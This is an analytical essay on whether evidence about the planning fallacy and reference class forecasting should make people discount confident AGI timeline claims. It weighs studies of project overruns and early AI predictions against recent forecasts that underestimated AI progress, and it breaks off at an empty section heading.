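# Should evidence on the planning fallacy change how much we discount confident AI timeline claims?

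## What the planning fallacy is and how reference class forecasting corrects it

Suppose someone who works on AI says artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive in two years. AGI is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, though definitions differ. A listener can take the date at face value or discount it by assuming a later date, allowing for a wider range of dates, or giving the speaker less weight.

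The best-known argument for discounting an AI timeline claim (a dated or probabilistic statement about when AI will reach a milestone) comes from the psychology of planning. People who plan a project usually expect to finish sooner than they do, even after years of finishing late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Governments that build railways and roads correct for it with reference class forecasting, which compares the planner's estimate with the record of similar projects. People disagree about whether this correction also works for AGI, and the answer depends partly on what the original experiments found, which is narrower than the name "planning fallacy" suggests.

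The term "planning fallacy" comes from *Intuitive Prediction*, a report that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) wrote for the US Defense Department and published as a paper in 1979. They observed that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, despite ample experience of missing their own schedules. Wishful thinking accounts for some of this, but the error also occurs when planners are penalized for it. Kahneman and Tversky argued that it also comes from how people think about a plan, because they study the parts of the job in front of them and neglect how similar jobs turned out.

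That habit leads to dates that are too early because many small risks combine into a large one. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, the workers don't strike and the weather holds. Each disruption is unlikely, so the planner ignores it. But if there are ten possible disruptions, each independent and with a one-in-ten chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. People do not do this calculation in their heads. Adding a safety margin does little to help, because the padded estimate stays too close to the original.

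*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) gives the definition that most later work follows. A person commits the planning fallacy by believing that their own project will go as planned while knowing that most similar projects ran late. The paper's main example is the Sydney Opera House, which planners in 1957 expected to open early in 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 for $102 million. Large projects are imperfect evidence because they often depend on untried technology and their promoters may have reasons to give a low figure, so Buehler and colleagues studied students.

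### Late, and still informative

Researchers telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing an honours thesis, and asked each for a best estimate of when it would be done. The average estimate was 33.9 days. The average thesis took 55.5 days, and the average for the whole group would be higher, because that figure excludes four students who still had not finished two semesters later. Only 29.7% met their own best estimate. The researchers had also asked when the students would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Only 48.7% finished by that date.

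The students' estimates were too optimistic but still informative. Predicted and actual times correlated at .77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so students who predicted later dates than their classmates tended to finish later. Anyone who knew that thesis students run about three weeks over could have added three weeks to each estimate and predicted finishing times far more accurately than someone who ignored the estimates.

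*Bias* is the average error in one direction, while *accuracy* is how small the errors are, whatever their direction. A plumber who always finishes two days after the promised date has a bias of two days and a typical miss of two days. A plumber who finishes ten days late on one job and ten days early on the next has no bias but a typical miss of ten days. Asking the thesis students for worst-case dates removed most of their bias but did not make their predictions more accurate. The worst-case dates were too early by only 6.9 days on average, against 21.6 days for their best estimates, but the typical miss was 23.2 days for the worst-case dates and 22.6 days for the best estimates.

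The students were also overconfident. In a follow-up, Buehler and colleagues asked 104 students about ordinary tasks for the coming week, such as writing an essay or repairing a bicycle, and how certain they were of finishing by the time they predicted. For academic work, their average certainty was 74%, but they finished only 37% of it on time. In another group, the figures were 83.5% and 43.6%. These students were poorly *calibrated*. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance actually happen. Telling students in advance that the researchers would check their predictions made no difference, which counts against the idea that they were trying to make a good impression.

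Some people are well calibrated. Kahneman and Tversky cited weather forecasters, whose ranges for the next day's temperature contained the true value about as often as the forecasters said they would. In other settings, when people gave a range that they were 98% sure contained some unknown quantity, the true value typically fell outside it more than 25% of the time instead of 2%. Kahneman and Tversky attributed the weather forecasters' success to seeing similar weather patterns repeatedly and learning the result the next day. Few other forecasters see similar cases so often or learn the results so quickly.

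Buehler and colleagues had 78 students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. About 71% of the students' remarks concerned their plans for the task and how it would go, while 7% concerned past experience of any kind and 3% concerned possible obstacles.

A fourth study tested a natural remedy, which is to make people think about the past. The researchers gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer logged when each student finished. Students in a control group predicted they would finish in 5.5 days on average, but took 6.8. Another group first recalled how they had done on similar assignments, and reported that they usually finished about a day before the deadline. They then predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3, so recalling the past had no detectable effect by itself. A last group also wrote a plausible story,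 based on their past experience, in which they finished *this* assignment at their usual time. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% of them finished by the date they had predicted, about twice the share in the control group.

Writing the story removed the bias but did not make the predictions more accurate. The control group's predictions were mostly too early, while the story group's were too early about as often as they were too late. The average error was 1.9 days in the story group and 1.8 days in the control group. A correction for the planning fallacy can therefore remove the bias without making any single forecast more reliable.

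The students who wrote the story did not just copy their history, which would have led them to predict finishing about a day before the deadline, well after most of them were done. Buehler and colleagues concluded that the students were right to expect to finish earlier than their record implied, but misjudged how much earlier. Remembering past delays may have failed to help on its own partly because students made excuses for them. Students who missed their date rated the cause as more temporary and more specific to the task than did students who met theirs. A student who blames a delay on a visit from relatives, for example, would see no reason to expect another delay next month.

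### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman experienced the planning fallacy himself before he had a theory of it. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, he recalls a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had an outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. He asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

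Then he asked Seymour Fox, the dean of a school of education and the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. Of the rest, he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. Asked how this team compared, Fox said it was below average, but not by much.

Fox, like everyone else, had written down an estimate of roughly two years. He knew the relevant history but had not connected it with his forecast, much like the students who recalled their past assignments but disregarded them. The team continued with the project. The textbook took eight years and was never used.

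Two terms used throughout the subject come from this episode. An *inside view* is a forecast based on the details and steps of the case at hand, such as how many chapters remain and how many weeks each will take. An *outside view* is a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out, and those cases are the *reference class*. The curriculum team's inside view was wrong because the chapters already written were the easy ones, enthusiasm was at its height, and nobody could have foreseen the specific divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems to come. An outside view accounts for such problems without having to predict each one, because the total time past teams took includes the time they lost to problems of their own.

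Kahneman himself calls the close match between Fox's figures and the final eight years a fluke that should not count as evidence. He claims only that the outside view, with a well-chosen reference class, gives a rough idea of where the answer lies and may show that the inside view is far off. People tend to leave the 40% failure rate out when they retell the story. Fox's history moved the date from two years to eight, but it also introduced a possibility that nobody on the team had considered, that the textbook would never be finished.

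### Do people ignore the past or misremember it?

Kahneman and Tversky assumed that people know how long past tasks took but fail to use that knowledge. Roy (2014), in *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism*, argues instead that people seldom time what they do and tend to remember tasks as shorter than they were, so their predictions are too short even when they consult memory. Some of the evidence fits this account better than Kahneman and Tversky's. People estimate well when they get frequent feedback on how long their tasks took, and experience with a task often makes underestimation worse, which would be odd if the problem were that people neglected their experience.

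If people underestimate how long tasks will take because they misremember how long past tasks took, giving them accurate durations should improve their predictions. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) gave people measured durations before they made their predictions. In one experiment, the figure was the average time other people had taken. Predictions became more accurate in all three experiments. By contrast, when Buehler and colleagues had students use their own recollections, the bias disappeared but accuracy did not improve.

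Later results are more mixed. In *Knowledge of Previous Tasks*, Thomas and König (2018) had 40 students format an essay on a computer. A week earlier, half of them had formatted the same essay and half had built a toy castle, and all of them had learned how long that first task took. The castle builders predicted 19.7 minutes for the essay and needed 38.1, while the students who had formatted it before predicted 33.4 and needed 30.1. Having done the same task made predictions much more accurate, but knowing its duration apparently did not help. In two further experiments, Thomas and König varied whether students received that figure or had a prompt to recall it, and the bias stayed the same.

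The two explanations disagree about unfamiliar work. Kahneman and Tversky held that the more unusual a problem seems, the more people neglect the record of past cases, so novelty should make forecasts worse. On Roy's account, people underestimate because they remember past tasks as shorter than they were. They have no such memory of a task they have never done, so novelty should weaken the bias or even reverse it. Students predicted that the toy castle, presumably the less familiar task, would take 20.5 minutes, and it took them 18.8. That slightly favors Roy's account, though a gap that small could be chance. Since nobody has ever built AGI, it would be rash to infer from the psychology alone that a forecast of it must be too early, as students' predicted thesis dates were.

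### Reference class forecasting

For a planner with a railway to build, the quarrel over causes makes little practical difference, because written records help against neglect and against bad memory alike. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned Kahneman and Tversky's advice into a procedure with these steps:

1. Choose a reference class of past projects, broad enough for statistics to mean something and narrow enough that the projects really resemble the new one.
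2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, which takes credible data on a sufficient number of projects.
3. Place the new project in that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

Nobody tries to foresee what in particular will go wrong. (Kahneman and Tversky's original version also had a formula for how far to move an expert's estimate towards the class average.)

*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) reports cost overruns, net of inflation, for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nine in ten went over budget, and estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used such records to work out "uplifts" for the British government, which are percentages to add to an estimated budget. The table shows the overruns beside the uplifts.

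| Type of project | Projects | Average overrun | Standard deviation | Uplift for 50% chance of staying in budget | Uplift for 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 38.4 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 62.4 | 23% | 55% |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 29.9 | 15% | 32% |

The standard deviation measures how widely overruns vary around their average. For bridges and tunnels, it is nearly twice the average, so the average overrun is a poor predictor of the overrun on any one bridge or tunnel.

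The first recorded use of reference class forecasting was on a tram line in Edinburgh in 2004. The promoters had put the base cost at £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and bias, for a total of about £320 million. Reviewers from the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the rail uplifts to the base cost instead. They calculated that the line needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. Ove Arup thought even these figures were low, because the uplifts assume a project is at final approval and the tram had not reached that stage.

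Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, tested the method on the costs of 18 road schemes. For each scheme, they calculated uplifts from the other 17 and checked whether those would have covered its cost. The uplift meant to suffice half the time did so in 9 of the 18 cases, and the one meant to suffice 80% of the time did so in 14, which is good calibration. But the schemes ranged from 52% under their estimates to 68% over, and a single uplift for the whole class can't distinguish those that will come in under from those that will run far over. The result was much the same for the students who wrote out a story from their past. Their predictions no longer erred mainly in one direction, but the errors still varied widely.

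Evidence from practice also supports the method, but less conclusively. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that Britain, which used the method, beat its target rate for finishing projects within budget by 12%, while the United States, which did not, fell short by 17%. But the two countries differ in many ways besides their forecasting. Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, tested the method on people's personal projects and got less biased predictions in three of four studies. British officials have kept the method. Their guidance for appraising transport schemes, *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, requires the allowance for bias to be based on an outside view.

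Reference class forecasting requires a class of comparable past cases. Flyvbjerg grants that choosing one is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky had gone further, writing that some problems are essentially unique, with little or no relevant record. One of their two examples was the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukemia. A date for AGI looks more like that than like a forecast for a tram line. Kahneman and Tversky suggested getting around this difficulty by comparing a different quantity. The costs of development projects in different technologies may not be comparable, but their percentage overruns can be compared quite well. Applied to dates, this means asking how far off earlier forecasts of the same general kind were, rather than how long this particular invention will take.

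### What a single date leaves out

The uplift for a 50% chance is a *median*, the value with even odds of a higher or lower result. For roads it is 15%, below the average overrun of 20.4%, because a few roads with very large overruns raise the average but barely affect the median. Dates behave the same way, but some things never happen. Fox's curriculum teams have no average completion time because 40% of them never finished, but they do have a median. Half of all the teams had finished once five in six of the eventual finishers had, so the median falls late in the range of seven to ten years. If more than half of the teams had given up, the median would have been "never".

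The *mode* is the single most likely value, and it can be well before the median. Someone who says "AGI in two years" at the end of 2026 might give a 15% chance to 2027, 20% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 5% to 2030, with the remaining half spread thinly over later decades and the possibility that AGI never arrives. Their modal forecast is 2028, but their median is the end of 2030. They are truthfully reporting the most likely year when they say "two years", even though they put the chance of AGI by the end of that year at only 35% and so think it will probably take longer.

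## The view that confident AI dates should be pushed back

A listener who doubts "AGI in two years" can simply assume a later date. That doesn't require thinking that AGI is impossible or that the speaker is lying. People who recommend it argue roughly as follows:

1. Building AGI is a large project, and nobody has done it before.
2. Large, novel projects run late.
3. People who announce a date for AGI take the inside view.
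4. Their dates are therefore probably too early, and a listener should move them later.

Flyvbjerg reports that large power plants, IT systems, aerospace projects and weapons overrun, just as railways and roads do. A Pentagon spy satellite program went $4 billion over budget, and the International Space Station went more than $5 billion over. These figures measure cost, but cost overruns and delays go together. In transport projects, each year of delay added 4.64 percentage points to the cost overrun. AGI looks harder to schedule than any of these projects, because engineers knew what a space station had to consist of and nobody has a comparable blueprint for AGI.

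### Ten steps in a row

A predicted date for AGI can be too early even if each step needed to meet it is likely to be on time. Suppose that meeting the date takes ten steps, such as building the data centers, finding the electricity to run them and getting AI systems to learn from experience as people do, and that each step has a 90% chance of being on time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are on time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

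Steps in a real program are seldom independent, because a surge of investment would speed up most of them and a chip shortage would delay most of them. Suppose the program is equally likely to face good or bad conditions, and each step has a 99% chance of being on time in good conditions and an 81% chance in bad ones. Each step still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all ten are on time rises to about 51%. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 90%.

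Having several routes to AGI also raises the chance of reaching it on time. If three independent approaches each have a 35% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds on time is 1 − (1 − 0.9¹⁰)³, or about 72%. Real approaches overlap, because they need the same chips and electricity. If the three approaches share five of their ten steps, the chance falls to 55%.

The answer also depends on how finely someone divides the work. Twenty steps at 90% each give a 12% chance, but splitting a step into smaller pieces doesn't make the job harder, so each piece should have a better chance than the original step. Anyone who adds steps without raising the chance of each can make almost any date look very unlikely. Multiplying also ignores that a step finished early can make up for one finished late. The calculation is a fair objection to a date that assumes every step will go to plan, but not to one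 that already allows for delays.

### What the pioneers predicted

AI has its own history of missed dates. In 1957, Herbert Simon gave a speech he had written with Allen Newell, who was, like him, a founder of the field. The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years. People who think AI dates come too early often cite these, along with later predictions by Simon and by Marvin Minsky, another founder.

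| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, though not in an official title match |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | In 1996 a program proved a conjecture that had stood for 60 years |
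| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | No agreed date |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about programs | 1967 | Hard to judge; computer models of thought were influential by the 1990s |
| Simon, 1960 | Within twenty years, machines will be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Wrong |
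| Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation", the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | Roughly the 1990s | Wrong |

Every prediction here with a clear outcome was too early. The mathematical one was partly wrong even allowing for the extra three decades. Sullivan (1997) pointed out in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* that the program did not discover the theorem. The mathematician Herbert Robbins had posed it in the 1930s.

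Simon and Newell's explanation of their dates is a clear case of the inside view. In extracts on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020), they cite recent programs and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". One program proved theorems, another played a fair game of checkers, and several played rudimentary chess. They also warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". Like Kahneman's curriculum team, they had finished some early pieces and judged the remaining work by those.

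When a computer scientist asked for the source of the chess prediction in 1998, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). Presumably he cared more about what computers would eventually do than about when they would do it.

Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of famous AI predictions in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* and dates Simon's line about "any work that a man can do" to 1960, though lists of failed predictions usually give 1965. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon said people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people would have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines were better at all of them, because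 the term only means that people are less far behind in those jobs than in others. Simon was still wrong about what machines would be capable of.

The most striking quotation is also the least reliable, and it should not count as evidence. Darrach (1970), in the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it. The article describes watching the robot Shakey at work, but Bert Raphael, one of the robot's makers, said that his team never gave Darrach a demonstration. It also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) still lists the quotation without Minsky's denial.

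A better example is I. J. Good, a British mathematician who kept revising his date. In 1959, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain was about 20 years away, or around 1979. By 1970, he expected a machine far cleverer than any person around 1994, give or take ten years. Over those 11 years, his date moved back by 15 years.

A few predictions that people remember because they failed are a poor sample of what the field believed. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists that Muehlhauser reports, 27% expected AI at the level of an adult human within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. But when Armstrong and Sotala compiled 95 predictions, they could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed.

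Someone who accepts that people finish later than they expect still has to decide how far to move a date, and the choice of example leads to very different plans. The chess prediction took four times its allotted ten years to come true, which would turn "AGI in two years" into eight years. The thesis students at Waterloo took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted, which would turn it into a little over three.

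### Marcus and Brooks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wants people to check a forecaster's record before repeating the forecast. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), he points out that Musk has moved a date for superhuman AI from 2025 to 2027, and he faults reporters for printing the new date without mentioning the old one. Marcus has twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply. Their dispute is over timing. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus writes that superintelligent machines will presumably exist eventually.

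Marcus thinks Musk's dates are too early because early dates raise his companies' share prices. This differs from the planning fallacy, which is an honest mistake. If Musk names dates to please investors, his record is a good reason to distrust him but a weak reason to distrust an engineer who gains nothing from an early date.

Marcus has been too confident in the other direction at least once. In 2022, he and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa offered to bet against Musk's 2029 date for AGI, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. One of their test tasks was to turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. AI systems already do this for new research results, about three years before the deadline. The bet covered other tasks too, so Marcus and Wadhwa may still be right about AGI.

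On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum company iRobot, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050. Many readers thought his dates were far too late. In the latest review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that his dates held up well and were, if anything, slightly too early. For example, he had thought a laboratory might demonstrate a robot carrying a package from a van into a house as early as 2025, but he had seen no such demonstration.

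The scorecard is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes sooner, so it still stands if the event comes 30 years later or never. The scorecard does show that events rarely came before Brooks's dates. He admits that he did not foresee how quickly launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would grow, from a total of 46 by the start of 2018 to 582 by the start of 2026. He also expected the next big thing in AI between 2023 and 2027, and it came in 2023, the first year he had allowed, with large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

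In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (summer 2026), an update, Brooks judged seven more predictions before their dates arrived and left 19 open. The open AI predictions are mostly about robots, such as dexterous hands (no earlier than 2030) and a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog (no earlier than 2048). Slow progress on hands is a good reason to doubt early dates for household robots. It matters less for AGI if AGI means cognitive work, and Musk's latest date explicitly excludes physical tasks.

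In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks says he thinks the delays arise because people confuse four processes that run at different speeds. A research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can build in months. Software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and a technology needs over 50 years of wide use to reshape the economy. In 1987 Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a freeway, and in 2026 driverless taxis were still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco. When a reader asked whether AI might be shortening these cycles, Brooks answered that in every one of his examples, people had believed their own time was different.

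Brooks takes an outside view, and how much it delays a date depends on the milestone. For AI to do most paid work by 2030, research, adoption and economic change would all have to happen within a few years, so Brooks's history counts heavily against that claim. The claim that some company will build AGI by 2030 requires only the research. Brooks counts about sixty years of research behind today's language models, but that figure doesn't show how many more years are needed.

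### Replies to the premises

One objection to calling AGI a project is that nobody manages it as a ministry manages a tram line. Several companies are competing to build it without an agreed specification, and the person who names the date may work for none of them. That person is forecasting what many other people will do, which is closer to predicting traffic than to planning a road. The difference seems to matter in Flyvbjerg's data. Among 183 roads, forecasters overestimated traffic about as often as they underestimated it, although half of their forecasts were off by more than 20%. Rail forecasters, by contrast, overestimated passenger numbers in nine out of ten projects. If AI forecasts resemble those for road traffic, they could be badly wrong without being consistently too early.

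Many forecasters now extrapolate from measurements of successive AI systems, so they aren't taking a purely inside view. They are using past cases, though these may be the wrong ones. Simon and Newell also appealed to the speed of progress and were misled. The inside view can be informative too, as it was for the thesis students.

The premise that such efforts run late needs the most evidence, and construction overruns and a few famous quotations from the 1950s and 1960s don't establish it for AI today. This premise also matters more than whether AGI is really a project, because a listener who doesn't think it is one can still use past AI forecasts as the reference class. There is still a case for a later date if those forecasts were mostly too early, but pushing dates back will make them less accurate if AI has recently tended to arrive before forecasters expected it.

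## The view that AI forecasts have mostly been too late

Since early 2025, AI has usually progressed faster than forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions of a year or less) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to give dates that were slightly too early.

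| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The best AI scores 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
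| People use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems used to score AI systems, made up of original math problems that typically take experts hours or days. In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. Yet even he expected AI to need until 2030 to score 97% on FrontierMath, and AI came within three points of that score more than three years earlier.

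Moving Todd's dates later would have made them less accurate. The thesis students at Waterloo took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted, and stretching Todd's forecast by the same factor would have put the 97% score in about 2033.

### A thirty-year wait that took 21 months

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a long-standing problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. The seven Millennium Prize problems each carry a $1 million prize. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that OpenAI announced on September 8, 2026, that AI had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

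Other forecasters were closer, but they also expected a longer wait. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median answer from 17 people to *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, though that question also requires a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, which takes time. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists and others, gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems by 2040. One early success doesn't prove that forecast wrong. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027 and calls that "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

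Mathematicians are arguing over credit for the Navier–Stokes result, Live Science reported in *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem*. But it is one of many results. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of papers in which AI did a substantial part of the work, lists 717 entries for named open problems. Of these, 103 remained open and 93 were only partly resolved. Among the 329 entries with a known year of origin, 68 were from before 1990.

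The December 2024 survey was the fourth in a series that Katja Grace, an AI researcher, began in 2016. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander checked the first two against events. The 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 gave dates for 32 milestones, and when Alexander checked, six of the dates had proved too early and six too late. The researchers surveyed in 2022 did much worse, with nine dates too late and none too early. ChatGPT reached five of those nine milestones three months after the survey ended, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. Others had been reached before the survey began, such as beating professional poker players, which a program did in 2019 and the researchers expected in 2027.

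Alexander suspects that people asked about an unfamiliar milestone choose a distance from the present that sounds reasonable, such as five years for something fairly hard. The same distance then gives a later date each time someone asks. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. The forecast for the mathematics question also moved later. In the 2023 edition, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, researchers expected a solution to a Millennium-type problem in 27 years, or around 2050. A year later, with the event less than two years away, they said 2054.

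These dates are closer to quick guesses than to confident claims. Respondents spend about a quarter of an hour on the whole questionnaire, and small changes in wording can move their answers by decades. In 2016, the median date for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but for every *occupation* it was 2138. Analysts also fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgment, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey that readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates. The 2054 date is good evidence that the field did not foresee AI's progress in mathematics, but weaker evidence about people who have carefully worked out a date for AGI.

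### Why the forecasts came out late

Todd traces his errors to two mistakes, one of which was expecting a fast trend to slow down. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often put his forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

Splitting the difference between an old trend and a faster new one leaves a large error when something grows by doubling. Suppose AI can do five-hour tasks, and that this length used to double every six months but has lately been doubling every three. A year from now, the old trend gives 20 hours and the new one gives 80. A forecaster who splits the difference by assuming three doublings will say 40 hours, half the true figure if the new trend holds.

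In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra made a forecast that soon looked too low. She works at METR, an organization that tests AI systems and measures their *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate. At the time, the best system succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a person five hours. If that length kept doubling at the rate it had since 2019, it would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra thought progress might have sped up, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours. Seven weeks later, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that a new system, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours. She now guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December.

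The 12-hour figure was very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its test had few long tasks and the system could already do most of them. At the old doubling rate, 12 hours would grow to a little under 40 by the end of the year, and in January Cotra had given a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Reaching 100 hours by then would take three doublings in ten months. Her first forecast was probably too low, but how much too low depends on whether the faster trend continued.

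Expecting a fast trend to slow down is a kind of outside view. Kahneman and Tversky's original method moved an expert's estimate towards the average of past cases, and Todd and Cotra both gave weight to the slower long-run average. This caution is usually sound, but it made their forecasts worse. The outside view can therefore produce dates that are too late when the past cases come from a slower period.

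Todd's other mistake was reading an exponential as a straight line. When a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, it has doubled, but it is natural to see a two-point gain and expect small gains to continue. Extending the straight line gives a score of 10% four years after the first score, while extending the doubling gives 32%.

Benchmark scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, so forecasters who try to correct for past underestimates can predict too much progress. In early 2025, some forecasters argued that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, would climb quickly because scores tend to do so once they reach the steep part of the curve. The median forecast for the end of the year was 88%, but the best score was 80.9%.

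### Late forecasts are easier to catch

Anyone who scores a set of forecasts before they are all due will find more that were too late than too early, even if the forecasters have no bias. If an event predicted for 2030 happens in 2026, it is clear by then that the forecast was too late. If the event is going to happen in 2040, nobody can show that the forecast was too early until 2030 has passed.

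Alexander's count for the 2022 survey has this problem. He was writing in 2023, and the earliest median date the researchers had given for any milestone was 2024, so no date could yet have proved too early. Nine dates proving too late within about a year is still a poor result, but the count of zero dates that were too early is uninformative. In October, Todd also scored forecasts for the end of 2026. He could see which forecasts AI had already beaten, but his own forecast that leading AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year by December may yet prove too high.

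Other scoring methods instead hide forecasts that were too late. Each edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. Its writers have graded 69 predictions so far, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. If most of these predictions say that something will happen within the year, most of the misses were too early. An event that came sooner than the writers expected would count as a hit.

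A fairer test is to score all the forecasts in a set with the same due date, after that date has passed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who answered a survey about the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
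| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, tasks from professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were too low on three questions, too high on two and about right on two. That is a much weaker pattern than Todd's, perhaps because these forecasters already expected fast progress. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Even so, they expected about half the revenue the companies achieved. Many assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold.

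The FrontierMath forecast was also less impressive than it looks. Some people answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and others answered afterwards. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025 was below the 24% that o3 had scored by the end of 2024. The later group had seen that score and forecast much higher.

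### One surprise or many?

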